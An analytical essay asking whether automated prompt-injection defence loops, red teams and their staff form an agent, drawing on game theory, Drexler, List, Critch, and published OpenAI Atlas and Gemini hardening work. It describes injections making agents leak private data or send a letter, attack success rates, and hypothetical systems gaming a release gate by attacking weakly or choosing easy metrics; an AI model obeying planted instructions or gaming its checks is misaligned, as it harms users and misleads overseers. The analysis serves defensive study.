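Suppose the filter gives each page a suspicion score. Harmless pages score up to 3 and injections score 6. Attackers can rewrite an injection to lower its score, but they won't lower it by more than 2 points. A training program that puts the cutoff halfway between the two groups sets it at 4.5, and attackers rewrite their pages to score just under that. Retraining on those pages moves the cutoff to about 3.75, which attackers can't get under, so they stop rewriting and send pages that score 6. If the program trains only on the latest pages, the cutoff then returns to 4.5 and rewritten injections get through again. Jury would have worked out in advance that any cutoff between 3 and 4 keeps the injections out even if attackers rewrite them.

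An operator who keeps the old attacks in the training data gets the same result without planning ahead. The rewritten pages stay in the library, so the cutoff stays near 3.75. An observer who saw only the cutoffs could easily mistake this memory for foresight.

The game assumes that Contestant knows the classifier exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops this assumption and has Contestant estimate the classifier from examples. People who attack a company's filter usually have to do the same. This matters for deterrence because the company's extra effort discourages only attackers who find out about it.

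Which side plans around the other also depends on who adapts faster. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) uses a spam filter as its running example. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing whatever gets past it. If the operator retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, later versions of the filter will classify most of those emails. Spammers then do better by writing emails that cause retraining to shift the filter in their favour. The slower player is the leader because it has to choose with the faster player's reaction in mind.

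A decision-maker can do better by following than by leading. In one model from Zrnic and colleagues, a decision-maker predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people can shift their features by a limited amount to raise their predicted scores. With a limit of 2 and a true coefficient vector of length 1, the decision-maker's loss beyond unavoidable noise is 0.40 if it leads and 0.25 if the people lead. The people also prefer to lead, because doing so raises their scores by 0.5 on average instead of 0.4. With a limit of 1 or less, the order makes no difference. Zrnic and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of logistic regression that ran for 50,000 updates of the slower player, though the gap closed in some settings.

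The weekly filter loop is slower than attackers who work in hours, so its operator leads. But a slow operator who only retrains on last week's attacks still ends up at the stable point. In Zrnic and colleagues' proof, the decision-maker reaches the leader's best result by deploying a slightly altered version, waiting for the opponents to adapt, recording the loss, and adjusting the next version accordingly. This takes time and many trials, but it doesn't require a model of the opponents.

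Automation could reverse the order of leader and follower. If an operator removed the human steps and updated every three hours, attackers who changed tactics once a week would become the leaders, and they would have a reason to plan their attacks around the loop's response. Zrnic and colleagues cite drivers for ride-hailing services who coordinated to log off, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and logged back on at the higher fare. Attackers might similarly plant crude injections that resemble a competitor's pages, so that the next filter blocks the competitor. Speeding up the loop may therefore reduce its need to plan ahead while giving its opponents more opportunity to do so.

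### Trying candidates and acting in the world

Trying out versions on a test machine is quite a different kind of optimization from trying them out on real attackers. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, separates the two kinds in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try any option, evaluate it, and try another, and only the final choice counts. A control process has only one path through the world, and each step has consequences and changes which steps are available later. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile. A later essay, *Control vs Selection*, describes the corresponding selection process as a device that can teleport its user to any point and back until the user finds the target.

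The filter loop combines search and control. During the week, the training program tries a huge number of parameter settings, none of which attackers notice. Releasing the new filter is an act of control, because attackers respond to it and the operator can't take back what they learn from it. Demski notes that chess programs have this structure too. A chess program plays one real game in which every move counts, and it chooses each move by searching through many possible continuations. He considers a controller that contains such a search clearly agent-like, though he suspects that things become agent-like somewhat before that point.

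A chess program searches through its opponent's possible replies, but the filter loop's training program compares settings only by how well they classify pages it already has. The release gate goes a little further and simulates one reply, since the red team tests the retrained filter with new attempts that stand in for the tactics attackers might try next. But the red team always makes 5,000 attempts, however hard the filter is to beat, so the loop has no way to predict how much people will attack or whether a stronger filter would make them lose interest.

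The gate also makes little use of this information, since it only accepts or rejects one candidate. An operator who trained ten candidates and released the one that best survived fresh attacks would be choosing a version by how well it performs after opponents respond. That would be a modest form of anticipatory optimization, with the red team as the model of the opponents. It would be a stronger form if the operator also considered an estimate of how many attackers would give up.

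Demski doubts that the distinction is clean. He leans towards separating work where only the end result matters from work where every outcome counts, but evolution is hard to place because it selects among variants that each live a real life. A long series of filter releases is hard to place for the same reason, since every release protects users and is also an experiment whose results affect the next one. An operator who wants to learn whether 0.65 beats 0.533 has to try it on live attackers, and users are less protected if it doesn't.

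In *Partial Agency*, Demski discusses systems that optimize through one channel of influence and ignore another. Some of his colleagues call this myopia, and others call it "stop-gradients" because the learner's gradient omits a term. Reactive retraining fits the description well, since it follows the first bracket in the deterrence example and drops the second. The loop is therefore myopic by construction, but the operator may have added something outside the training program that restores the missing term.

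### Influence that no learner seeks

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. For example, a system that recommends news can improve its accuracy by predicting clicks better, or by changing its audience until clicks are easier to predict. They call an incentive to cause such shifts hidden from a learner if the learner wouldn't come to act on it even with unlimited training. They asked whether changing the training method, but not the measure of performance, could reveal a hidden incentive to the learner.

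In one of two very simple tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so zero is the best prediction for both. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes exactly zero at the next step and is therefore easy to predict. The wrong prediction adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but improves the score later.

In the other, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward and takes a full point off the next one. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The training deliberately counted only the current reward, so the learners should have defected.

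With ordinary training, the learners passed both tests and almost never gave up present reward for future reward. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, the outer loop overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed the tests. Some learners had happened to cooperate and scored higher, so the outer loop copied them. More frequent copying also made failure more common.

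Krueger and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the cause. In the first, they replaced the copying with an outer loop that maximized total reward over an interval. The learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step, which suggests that the outer loop supplies a longer horizon. The second experiment had no outer loop, yet a short-sighted learner using Q-learning, a common method, kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. It rarely changed its move, so its experience of cooperating came mostly from steps that followed cooperation, and this made cooperation look better than it was. So a learner won't necessarily stay short-sighted just because it has no outer loop.

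Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners among copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner comes next. This brought cooperation close to its original level in both tests, though cooperation still reached 20 percent in the prisoner's dilemma with ten learners and copying after every step.

Context swapping, the proposed remedy, didn't work in a simulation of news recommendation, in which showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users drifted away if they disliked what they saw. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, and each trial that used population-based training had 20 learners. This outer loop raised accuracy and also made the audience and its interests change faster. The extra change appeared only among learners that were more than 60 percent accurate. Below that level, the outer loop was associated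 with less change than usual.

The deterrence example shows how this could happen in an update loop. Suppose the operator runs the service in many regions, each with its own attackers. Every week a job in each region sets effort to t = m·z, where z is last week's attack volume and m is a setting that varies slightly between regions. With m = 1 this is reactive retraining. Every few months, a script copies the settings of the regions with the lowest losses to those with the highest. Losses settle at 0.391 where m is 1 and at 0.378 where m is about 1.37, so the script moves the whole company toward 1.37 and an effort of 0.65. The higher setting spreads because deterring attackers lowers losses, even though no weekly job takes deterrence into account and the script contains no description of attackers.

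If attackers stopped responding to the defence, the script would drift back toward m = 1, so it passes a version of Kenton and colleagues' test with respect to the attackers' behaviour. An automated loop can thus adapt to the consequences of its influence on opponents without containing anything that looks like a plan.

This depends on how the operator assigns credit. Suppose all the regions face the same attackers, who respond to the company's average defence. A single region that tries m = 1.37 then sets effort to 0.73 against a volume of 0.533. Its loss is 0.410, while its neighbours stay at 0.391 and benefit from any slight deterrence it provides, so the script discards the setting. Shared attackers have the same effect as context swapping, and many real attackers probably are shared, since anyone can plant an injection on a page that people read in every region.

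The invented filter loop has no such script, and its gate scores each version before release, before any real attacker has responded to it. Its automated part therefore gives no advantage to a version that influences attackers. Staff would create that advantage, perhaps without noticing, if they compared training methods by the attacks users report over several months. The claim that an outer loop can favour influence that no inner learner seeks therefore holds only for outer loops that score results after opponents respond and credit those results to the version that caused them.

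The experimental evidence is early. Krueger and colleagues used tiny learners, and nothing in their tests was trying to defeat them. They also built the data shifts into the environments, so their results show whether training exploits such shifts, not how common the shifts are. The closest recent work studies drift across a series of models, but doesn't test whether an outer loop selects models for causing that drift. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) studies language models that train on text from earlier models, and finds that the resulting drift depends strongly on the human data. Harmful shifts were larger when the wording of that data was more varied, and smaller when its quality was higher or its meaning more varied. Hardt's 2026 paper also covers such loops and gives conditions under which the effect of the starting model fades.

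An operator that serves several regions could run such a test by rotating versions among them, so that each version faced attackers who had adapted to another version. If a version lost its advantage after rotation, the advantage probably came from influencing attackers rather than from better filtering. An advantage that survived would be harder to interpret, because swapping failed in the news simulation.

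## Whether rivals, tools and people in one loop form a single agent

The staff of an update loop would pass most tests for goal-directedness even without the loop. Anyone who calls the loop itself an agent therefore has to show that its parts form a single unit, and they don't look much like one. The red team and the training program work against each other every week, and the people around them have their own aims.

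### Drexler's case against adding agents together

Drexler argues in sections 6.7 to 6.9 of his 2019 report that a set of agents, even rational ones, need not amount to a larger agent. He starts from the lack of a canonical way to add up what different agents want. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so doubling all of an agent's numbers leaves its preferences unchanged. Suppose an engineer rates a strict filter at 10 and a lenient one at 4, while the head of customer support rates them at 2 and 6. The totals favour the strict filter by 12 to 10. Doubling the support head's numbers doesn't change what she wants, but the totals then favour the lenient filter by 16 to 14. The two have no definite joint preference until somebody decides how much weight to give each of them.

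Drexler notes that rational agents also need not reach even a Pareto optimal outcome, which is one where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Suppose the red team and the retraining team share a set of machines. Each team reserves more hours than it needs in case the other takes them, so half the machines stand idle while both teams have jobs waiting. Both would gain if both stopped, but neither wants to be the only one to stop. A single agent in charge of both red-teaming and retraining would run the waiting jobs on the idle machines.

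These points show that a set of agents doesn't have to act like one agent, but a particular set still might. In the invented company, somebody has already combined some of the agents' goals through the release gate, which fixes how many missed attacks and how many false alarms are acceptable. An operator can impose these limits even though they aren't a canonical way to combine the goals, and they resolve the conflict between the engineer and the head of support for as long as both abide by them.

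Drexler's next argument, which he calls more fundamental, is that someone dealing with several agents can question one of them or its competitor. Treating the agents as a single entity assumes a limit on communication that doesn't exist, so he concludes that the single-agent and multi-agent models are not structurally equivalent.

The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), counts firms and states among the clearest examples of group agents, collectives that have beliefs and aims of their own and act on them. Their members may disagree deeply and even struggle for power. A finance minister and the minister's chief rival, for example, may give an ambassador different accounts of the same budget. In List's view, such conflict doesn't count against the agency of the whole as long as we still need to treat it as an agent to explain what it does.

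If having members who can be addressed individually ruled out agency, no corporation would be an agent. Some philosophers would accept that. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) contrasts the view that a corporation is itself an agent with the view that collectives have only the aggregated agency of their members. Drexler doesn't need to take a side. He wanted to show that a set of services isn't equivalent to a unitary AGI, and he succeeds. An overseer who doubts one service's answer can ask a rival service, which is useful for safety whether or not the set counts as an agent in some looser sense.

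His argument also suggests testing whether one can address the group as a whole. One can address a company through an authorized manager, whose signature on a contract binds it, but not by chatting with the accountant. The filter pipeline has no such channel. An engineer can send a page to the filter or request attacks from the red team, but she can't ask the pipeline whether it would accept more false alarms this month in return for fewer attacks. She would have to ask the people who set the gate. This is a reason to look for an agent in the company rather than in the pipeline.

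In section 6.9, Drexler concedes that people could combine services into a system with all the behaviour of a unitary AGI. He expects perverse interactions among services to be routine, and therefore familiar to the researchers who deal with them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is less reassuring. It cites Drexler's services as one possible origin of group agents such as fully automated corporations. It also suggests that if specialization makes AI more efficient, specialized systems will have to coordinate, and group agency may easily emerge from that coordination. If so, dividing work among narrow services could help to produce a single agent, even though the division seems to prevent one.

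### A contest that serves one side

Drexler thinks clients benefit from rivalry between components. He gives the example of generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces imitations of real data and another learns to tell the imitations from the real data.

The red team and the filter are rivals of this kind. Let S(θ, φ) be the share of attacks that succeed when the filter has parameters θ and the red team follows strategy φ, and let F(θ) be the false alarm rate. The red team tries to make S large, and training tries to make it small. Written as a single problem, the contest is

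min over θ of max over φ of S(θ, φ), subject to F(θ) < 0.5 percent.

The inner maximum is the worst that the red team can do to a given filter. The outer minimum is the least bad of these worst cases across all the filters, and it determines which filter is chosen. Suppose three filters meet the limit on false alarms, and attackers have two tricks, hiding text in a page and splitting instructions across several pages.

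| Filter | Success with hidden text | Success with split pages | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| C | 2.5% | 0.75% | 2.5% |

If 90 percent of last week's attacks used hidden text, filter A would have done best against them, letting through 0.75 percent. It would let through four times that share once attackers switched to split pages. Filter B is the minimax choice because its worst-case rate is lower.

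It is odd to ask what goal the pair as a whole has, because its members' goals cancel out. The red team scores S and the filter scores −S, so the total is zero whichever filter faces whichever attack. An agent that cared only about the total would be indifferent between A, B and C. The contest nevertheless leads to B, so the objective it serves can't be the sum of its members' objectives.

The objective belongs to whoever put the minimum on the outside of the formula. The red team's effort measures how badly a filter can perform, and the operator uses that measurement to choose a filter. Both components therefore serve the standing aim, although the red team works toward successful attacks.

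A thief who wanted reliable attacks could reverse the order, and choose the mix of attacks that gets the most past the filter that best blocks it. In this example he would use each trick half the time, which gets at least 1.5 percent of attacks past every filter, the same number the operator reaches. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two orders always give the same value in games of pure opposition between two players with finitely many options, provided they can choose at random. Real filters are neural networks with a vast range of settings, so the order may matter for them. But where the theorem holds, you can't tell from the value of the contest whether someone is building a defence or producing attacks. The difference is in what they release, since the operator releases the filter and keeps the attacks private, and the thief would do the opposite.

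This places the aim outside the pair. Rivals can still belong to one agent, as when the muscles that bend and straighten an arm pull against each other while a person picks up a cup. The filter and the red team could likewise be parts of a larger agent, but this comparison gives us no reason to think that the two form an agent by themselves.

The standing aim depends on a red team that tries hard to win, so giving the two components a shared aim could even harm the operator. If the company merged them into one system and rewarded it whenever a version passed the gate, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to attack weakly. The measured rate would fall below 2 percent while real attackers continued to succeed.

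In section 20, Drexler says that collusion between AI systems is easier when a few actors with similar histories and objectives meet repeatedly and can observe one another's actions, and harder when there are many diverse actors, opposed objectives and one-off decisions. The filter loop has only two main components and they interact every week, so its protection against collusion comes mostly from their opposed objectives. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, they can't both gain by colluding. This could change if the operator also rewarded the red team for variety, because the red team could then send strange but weak attacks and both components would score well. Drexler's remedy is to use several diverse critics, any one of which could disrupt the collusion, and fixed systems that carry no memory from one problem to the next. For the filter, this might mean hiring red teams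 from different suppliers and starting each one afresh every week.

Drexler argues that a set of systems built in this way can give trustworthy answers even if nobody trusts its members individually. I find this persuasive, but it means the whole can have an important property that none of its parts has, so we can't dismiss an aim of the whole merely because no component has it.

Researchers have begun to develop tests for such aims. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) presents a framework for assessing when a group of language-model agents acts as if it were one agent with a coherent goal, and for ruling this out under certain conditions. One proposed use is to check debate, in which models argue against each other, for unintended goals that are hard to see.

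*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tests instead whether a group is integrated or just a loose aggregation. It measures synergy, which is information that members carry jointly but not separately. If two coins are tossed, for example, neither coin alone shows whether they match. The red team and the filter might score high on such a measure, because the success rate depends on how a week's attacks fit that week's filter. But two chess players also fit this description, and nobody considers them a single agent. The paper concludes that effective groups need shared objectives as well as complementary contributions, and the red team and the filter have no objective in common.

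### How a group can hold a view of its own

The theory of group agency that List developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit gives more exact conditions. An intentional agent has representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be, and it can interact with its environment on the basis of these states. List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it. The conditions don't require a brain, and List suggests that we can regard a group agent as an artificial intelligence whose hardware consists of people and their organization.

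He argues for taking group agency literally because social scientists can't make sense of what some organizations do without treating them as agents. If a good explanation requires something, as with gravity, that is a provisional reason to think it is real. But he doesn't extend this to every joint effort. When workers strike or villagers provide a public good together, he still counts only the individuals as agents.

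Without people, the pipeline arguably meets the three conditions through its measured success rate, target and retraining, but a thermostat would meet them on an equally generous reading. List accepts that agents can be simple, although he thinks some limited AI systems may be better viewed as advanced tools. How a group handles conflicts among its own judgments helps distinguish a group agent from a crowd with a rule.

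Suppose three reviewers at the company, Asha, Ben and Carla, have to decide whether to release an emergency fix. Unscheduled releases disturb users, so the reviewers agree to release it only if the attack is serious and the fix is safe.

| Reviewer | Is the attack serious? | Is the fix safe? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
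| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for releasing the fix while a different majority rejects the release. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

A committee that only adds up votes would leave conflicts between its decisions unresolved. It might tell customers on Monday that the attack is serious and that it has a safe fix, then refuse on Tuesday to release the fix. If somebody asks on Wednesday whether the company should switch off page reading until the danger has passed, then going by Monday's votes it should release the fix instead, but the committee has already voted against that.

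A committee that noticed the conflict could keep its two premises and release the fix, against the votes of Ben and Carla. Or it could keep the refusal and withdraw a premise, perhaps by recording that the fix isn't safe enough, although Asha and Carla thought it was. Either way, it adopts a position that a vote on that question alone wouldn't have produced. If the committee treats that position as binding, the position also limits what it can consistently decide next month, even if Ben has left by then.

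A committee that repairs inconsistencies in its judgments has a better claim to agency than one that only tallies votes, because an agent's beliefs have to fit together well enough to guide what it does. The repaired judgments also belong to the committee itself, while the tally is only a record of what three people thought on a certain day.

A group can even reach a decision that every member opposes. Suppose the reviewers also require that the attack is still under way. Asha doubts only this condition, Ben doubts only that the fix is safe, and Carla doubts only that the attack is serious. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so a committee that bases its decision on these votes releases the fix, even though all three reviewers oppose the release. List refers to formal results about such cases. A group's attitudes can depend entirely on its members' attitudes, yet its view on an issue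 need not follow from their views on that same issue.

This doesn't prove that the committee has a mind of its own. In the original case, Ben can see that voting on the premises will lead to a release he opposes. If he falsely reports that the attack isn't serious, he and Carla outvote Asha and the fix isn't released. Two of the three members then privately reject the committee's official belief, and Ben's tactics explain that belief better than any reasoning by the committee. *Accounting for groups* raises a related doubt. It uses records of deliberation at a powerful international regulatory board to argue that the board violated each of List and Pettit's axioms in ways that can be explained through the individuals. A real release committee would probably violate them too. For example, Ben might informally ask Carla why she isn't worried, and one of them might change a vote.

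A short script could also collect the votes on the premises and work out the conclusion. Its results on this question would always be consistent, but installing it wouldn't turn three reviewers into a single agent. The ability to handle conflicts that no rule covers seems to be better evidence of agency, because someone has to decide which judgment to give up.

Such conflicts arise in the filter loop. Suppose the red team's success rate falls to 1.5 percent in a week when user reports of successful attacks double. The scripts compare 1.5 percent with the 2 percent limit, so the attack test passes. The staff have to decide which measure to believe, and may conclude that the red team's attacks no longer resemble real ones. On List's account, then, there is a reasonable case that the company's staff form a group agent that uses the pipeline, and a much weaker case that the pipeline alone is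 one.

### Processes that outlast their participants

A group may also stay on course without settling any conflicts of judgment. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes people walking together to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front chooses the way. The process is robust because it survives such disturbances, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who performs which step. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that roles explain the outcome of such processes better than particular agents do.

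Critch's main example is a set of stories about an economy that gradually excludes people. Software replaces managers before engineers in one story and after them in another, and in a third, banks automate themselves to keep up with their fastest customers. All the stories end with companies that no longer need people and use up resources that people need to survive. Critch attributes this shared ending to competitive pressure to produce, which he regards as a control loop that works however the details turn out.

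The filter loop is similarly robust because it keeps returning to its target while its staff and software change. Critch observes that it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than just one member. Likewise, an engineer who thinks the filter blocks too many harmless pages would achieve little by labelling her share more leniently, because the other labels would outweigh hers. She would do better to get the limit on false alarms changed.

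Critch declines to call these processes agents because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who want to use the term, he informally defines a process that runs on agents as an agent itself if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of them. The filter loop seems to qualify. Its boundary cuts across the engineer's, since it includes her working hours but not her evenings, and it would keep running if she resigned.

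But a queue outside a bakery seems to qualify too. It closes up when somebody leaves, and by noon everyone in it is different. Nobody thinks the queue itself wants bread, because we can explain everything it does by the customers wanting bread and knowing the custom of waiting their turn. So a process can be very stable without having aims of its own.

Drexler calls tendencies of this kind "tropisms", the biological term for movements such as a plant's bending toward light. He means system-wide tendencies that arise from local incentives without anyone or anything planning them. In section 19.8, he denies that a system with tropisms is equivalent to an agent with a will. He also considers it circular to argue that a diffuse system would take steps to become such an agent, presumably because a system that takes steps toward a goal is already an agent.

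Somebody planned the low attack rate, however, so it isn't a tropism. The filter loop has a stored target, which the queue lacks. "Tropism" better fits something that no one at the company has written down, such as a gradual loss of human jobs in the loop. That can happen without any manager wanting a loop without people, because each may be content with the one saving they approved.

Readers of Critch's post disagreed about how much such processes matter. One reviewer valued the post for showing that serious risks don't depend on an agent taking over the world. Another thought that the biggest problems concern agency and that the post draws attention away from them. The first reviewer also doubted the assumption that economic actors always make the most efficient change, since large firms can remain inefficient for a long time. A filter company with few competitors could keep its labellers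 for years because nobody bothers to replace them.

### Removing the people one job at a time

Suppose the company removes people from the loop, as Ngo expects efficiency to require, by automating five jobs in turn: labelling the pages, writing attacks, signing off releases, choosing the metric, and deciding whether to stop the loop. The point at which the pipeline becomes an agent depends on how one defines agency.

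| What makes something an agent | Job whose transfer makes the pipeline an agent |
|---|---|
| It adapts to changed consequences | Labelling, if the labels record what the assistant does |
| It carries out what it has calculated | Sign-off |
| It reconciles its own judgments and acts on them | Sign-off, if the replacement can resolve conflicting evidence |
| Its objective comes from no one else | Choice of metric, if no human instruction settles the choice |
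| It acts without needing permission | Power to stop |
| It is a robust process running on other agents | None, because the loop with its staff already qualified |

A labelling program that imitates the staff's past labels keeps applying their old judgments, so the pipeline becomes faster but acquires no new aim. But under the definition from Kenton and colleagues, labels that record how a test copy of the assistant behaves can be enough to move the agency from the operator's staff into the pipeline, at least for harm that the test copy can reveal. Under the other definitions, the agency moves later or not at all.

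Losing human attack writers matters more for the accuracy of the loop's measurements than for whether the loop is an agent. Suppose staff had still been writing 50 attacks a week by hand to cover tricks the automated red team hadn't learned. Without them, the pipeline generates both the attacks and the defenses, so its measurements may drift away from what real attackers do. The operator still controls the minimax objective and decides to release the filter and not the attacks.

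Handing sign-off to a script turns a tool into an agent by Karnofsky's test. On List's account, whether the pipeline is an agent depends on what replaces the person who signed. That person could also notice when the evidence didn't fit together, which a script with two thresholds can't do. A language model could compare the user reports with the red team's results and hold back a version because it gave the reports more weight. If it kept to such judgments in later rounds, the case for calling the pipeline an agent would be roughly as strong as the case for the committee that repairs its own votes.

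Letting a program choose the metric can change whose aim the loop serves, depending on the program's instructions. If executives tell it to revise the target every quarter by choosing whichever measure best predicts customers' losses, the loop still serves their aim, which they have stated more generally. If their instructions don't settle the choice, the target comes from the pipeline. It might also be a poor target, since a program that is rewarded whenever a version passes would learn to choose an easy test.

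Drexler's account of bounded services also stops applying here. Every earlier job could be a task that somebody ordered, but a program that sets its own targets for an indefinite series of rounds is not doing such a task. Drexler doubts that companies will go so far, and he argues in Section 27 of his report that competition gives them little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems. This is more plausible for the choice of products than for a number in a settings file, which an executive may not recognize as strategic.

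An operator is by definition able to stop the loop, so a company that gives up this power is no longer its operator. Losing it would make any agent in the pipeline far more dangerous, but it wouldn't create one. For example, nobody can recall a satellite that has run out of fuel, but the satellite still has no aims. An agent also doesn't need to be free of other people's permission. Employees are agents even though their company can dismiss them at any time.

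On Critch's informal definition, the process included both the staff and the software from the beginning, so the company was never moving an agent. Each transfer only changed which of them carried out the process. This is a fair description of how the loop persists, but it can't help an executive decide which transfer to refuse.

A company doesn't stop being an agent when something inside it becomes one. A firm and its chief executive, for example, can both be agents. Saying that agency moves from the operator to the pipeline can therefore also mislead. As long as the pipeline chooses what the company would have chosen, an observer gains little by treating them as two agents. But suppose the executives cut the machine budget, expecting fewer releases, and the pipeline switches to a metric it can meet with 500 attempts instead of 5,000. To predict the next release, an observer would then have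 to know what the pipeline is aiming at as well as what the company wants.

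## What loops now in use show about who sets the goals and who acts

Operators have had to decide which jobs in an update loop to automate, and some have published some of their choices. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both described how they harden a model against prompt injection. They explain in detail how software finds attacks, but say much less about who decides that a new version is ready.

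### OpenAI's browser agent

OpenAI's loop protects the agent in its Atlas browser, the one that sent a resignation letter in internal testing. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to plant instructions that make the browser agent do something harmful, such as moving money. Some of these tasks take the browser agent tens or hundreds of steps, so the attacking model may not receive the result of an attack for a long time.

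OpenAI lets this attacker see the browser agent's reasoning, which is hidden from outsiders. The company hopes this advantage will help it find weaknesses before anyone else does. It reports that the attacker came up with strategies that appeared in neither its human red-teaming campaign nor outside reports.

When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains new versions of the browser agent against it, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. The company also uses attack records to improve the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context. The loop can also include tactics that real attackers use. By December 2025, OpenAI had released a version trained this way to all Atlas users.

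OpenAI's loop includes a wider range of repairs than the invented scripts, but the company doesn't explain how it chooses among them. It says the attacker's findings help its own work on the safeguards, which suggests that people still choose the repairs.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the standing aim is "to stay ahead of our adversaries" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Unlike the invented company's 2 percent target, which can be met for the week, this aim has no point at which the company has done enough. OpenAI also expects that prompt injection will probably never go away completely. The objector's picture of a loop that selects endlessly therefore fits Atlas well. In the published account, though, the company and its executives hold this aim, while the training program works only from attacks that succeeded. OpenAI gives no success rates, so outsiders can't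 tell how far ahead it is.

### Google DeepMind's Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates. In the tests, a user asks Gemini to summarize an email or calendar invitation, and a planted instruction tells the model to send the user's private information to an attacker. Before each test, the researchers chose the type of private information, the format of the planted text and the tool that could leak the information. They then created 2,000 conversations with made-up private data for each combination.

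Software searched for planted texts that would work across many of these conversations. A program counted an attack as successful if Gemini called the right tool and included the private data in the call. In every combination tested on an undefended Gemini 2.0, at least one of three search methods found a text that worked in more than 70 percent of the test conversations. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

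This way of counting successes is relevant to Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent because the check depends on what the model does after reading the attack. Unlike the invented pipeline, a training process that uses such a check can respond to consequences, at least inside the simulation.

To prepare the training data for Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues built a varied set of conversations and inserted thousands of successful attacks. They then needed an example of the right behaviour for each one. They got it by running the model again with an added warning against revealing private information, and used another model to discard any response that still followed the attacker. They trained Gemini on the remaining examples and also used reinforcement learning. Afterwards they searched for new attacks against the new model, with these success rates:

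| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search over wordings | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| A writer model with a critic model | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random additions to a text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by about 47 percentage points on average, but an attacker can pick the method that works best. Against the calendar tool, which Shi and colleagues left out of the training data, the best method still succeeded 94.6 percent of the time. The worst case hardly improved there, even though random additions stopped working entirely.

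They also tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks that software had developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92 percent of the time against the old model and 18 percent against the new one. Shi and colleagues point out that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had relied on this test alone. Whoever chooses the test therefore strongly influences whether a round looks successful.

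Shi and colleagues write that they didn't influence the choice of the final Gemini model beyond the normal selection process, so there was apparently no separate check, like the invented company's release gate, that let their attack results block a model. Google also puts other safeguards around the model. When the researchers added the warning to Gemini 2.5, the figure fell from 94.6 percent to 6.2 percent.

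This weakens the objector's second premise, that the loop selects changes by their effect on its standing aim. Resistance to attack shaped the training data, but Google also had to choose a model for release that served all its other goals for Gemini. The researchers required that greater security not unduly harm the model's usefulness.

### One model on both sides

The same model can also be both the automated attacker and the defender. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to write attacks and to respond to them. A separate program, called a reward model, scored the results to determine which side had won. They tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. Safety improved by up to 95 percent across 14 benchmarks, and the attacks were 17.8 percent more varied, as measured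 by similarity in meaning.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee that the defender will respond safely to any attack if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Training may not reach that state, and the guarantee presumably covers only what the reward model scores as safe.

The study shows that the parts of a loop can be merged and still have separate goals. The attacker and the defender share every parameter, yet one gains exactly what the other loses. The loop therefore has one agent if we count networks and two if we count goals. A third goal, making the model safer, came from the researchers who set up the contest.

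They contrast their method with the usual practice of patching a model after attackers have exploited it. In self-play, the defender meets attacks that have already adapted to it. This makes the training closer to anticipatory optimization, but the model playing the attacker never stops attacking or switches to another target, so the defender can't learn to deter attackers.

### Software that chooses the repair

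In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner described software that does more of the work that staff do in the invented loop. Their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to fix ten kinds of failure in smaller models, including obeying planted instructions, deceiving users and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth).

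A run begins with four agents that survey the research literature. Five automated researchers then work on one failure in parallel. Each reads the survey and the results so far, proposes a training method and writes a short paper about it. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checks the code against a set of rules. If it approves, the researcher trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scores the result and posts it for the other researchers. This continues for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving.

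The score measures how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method closes:

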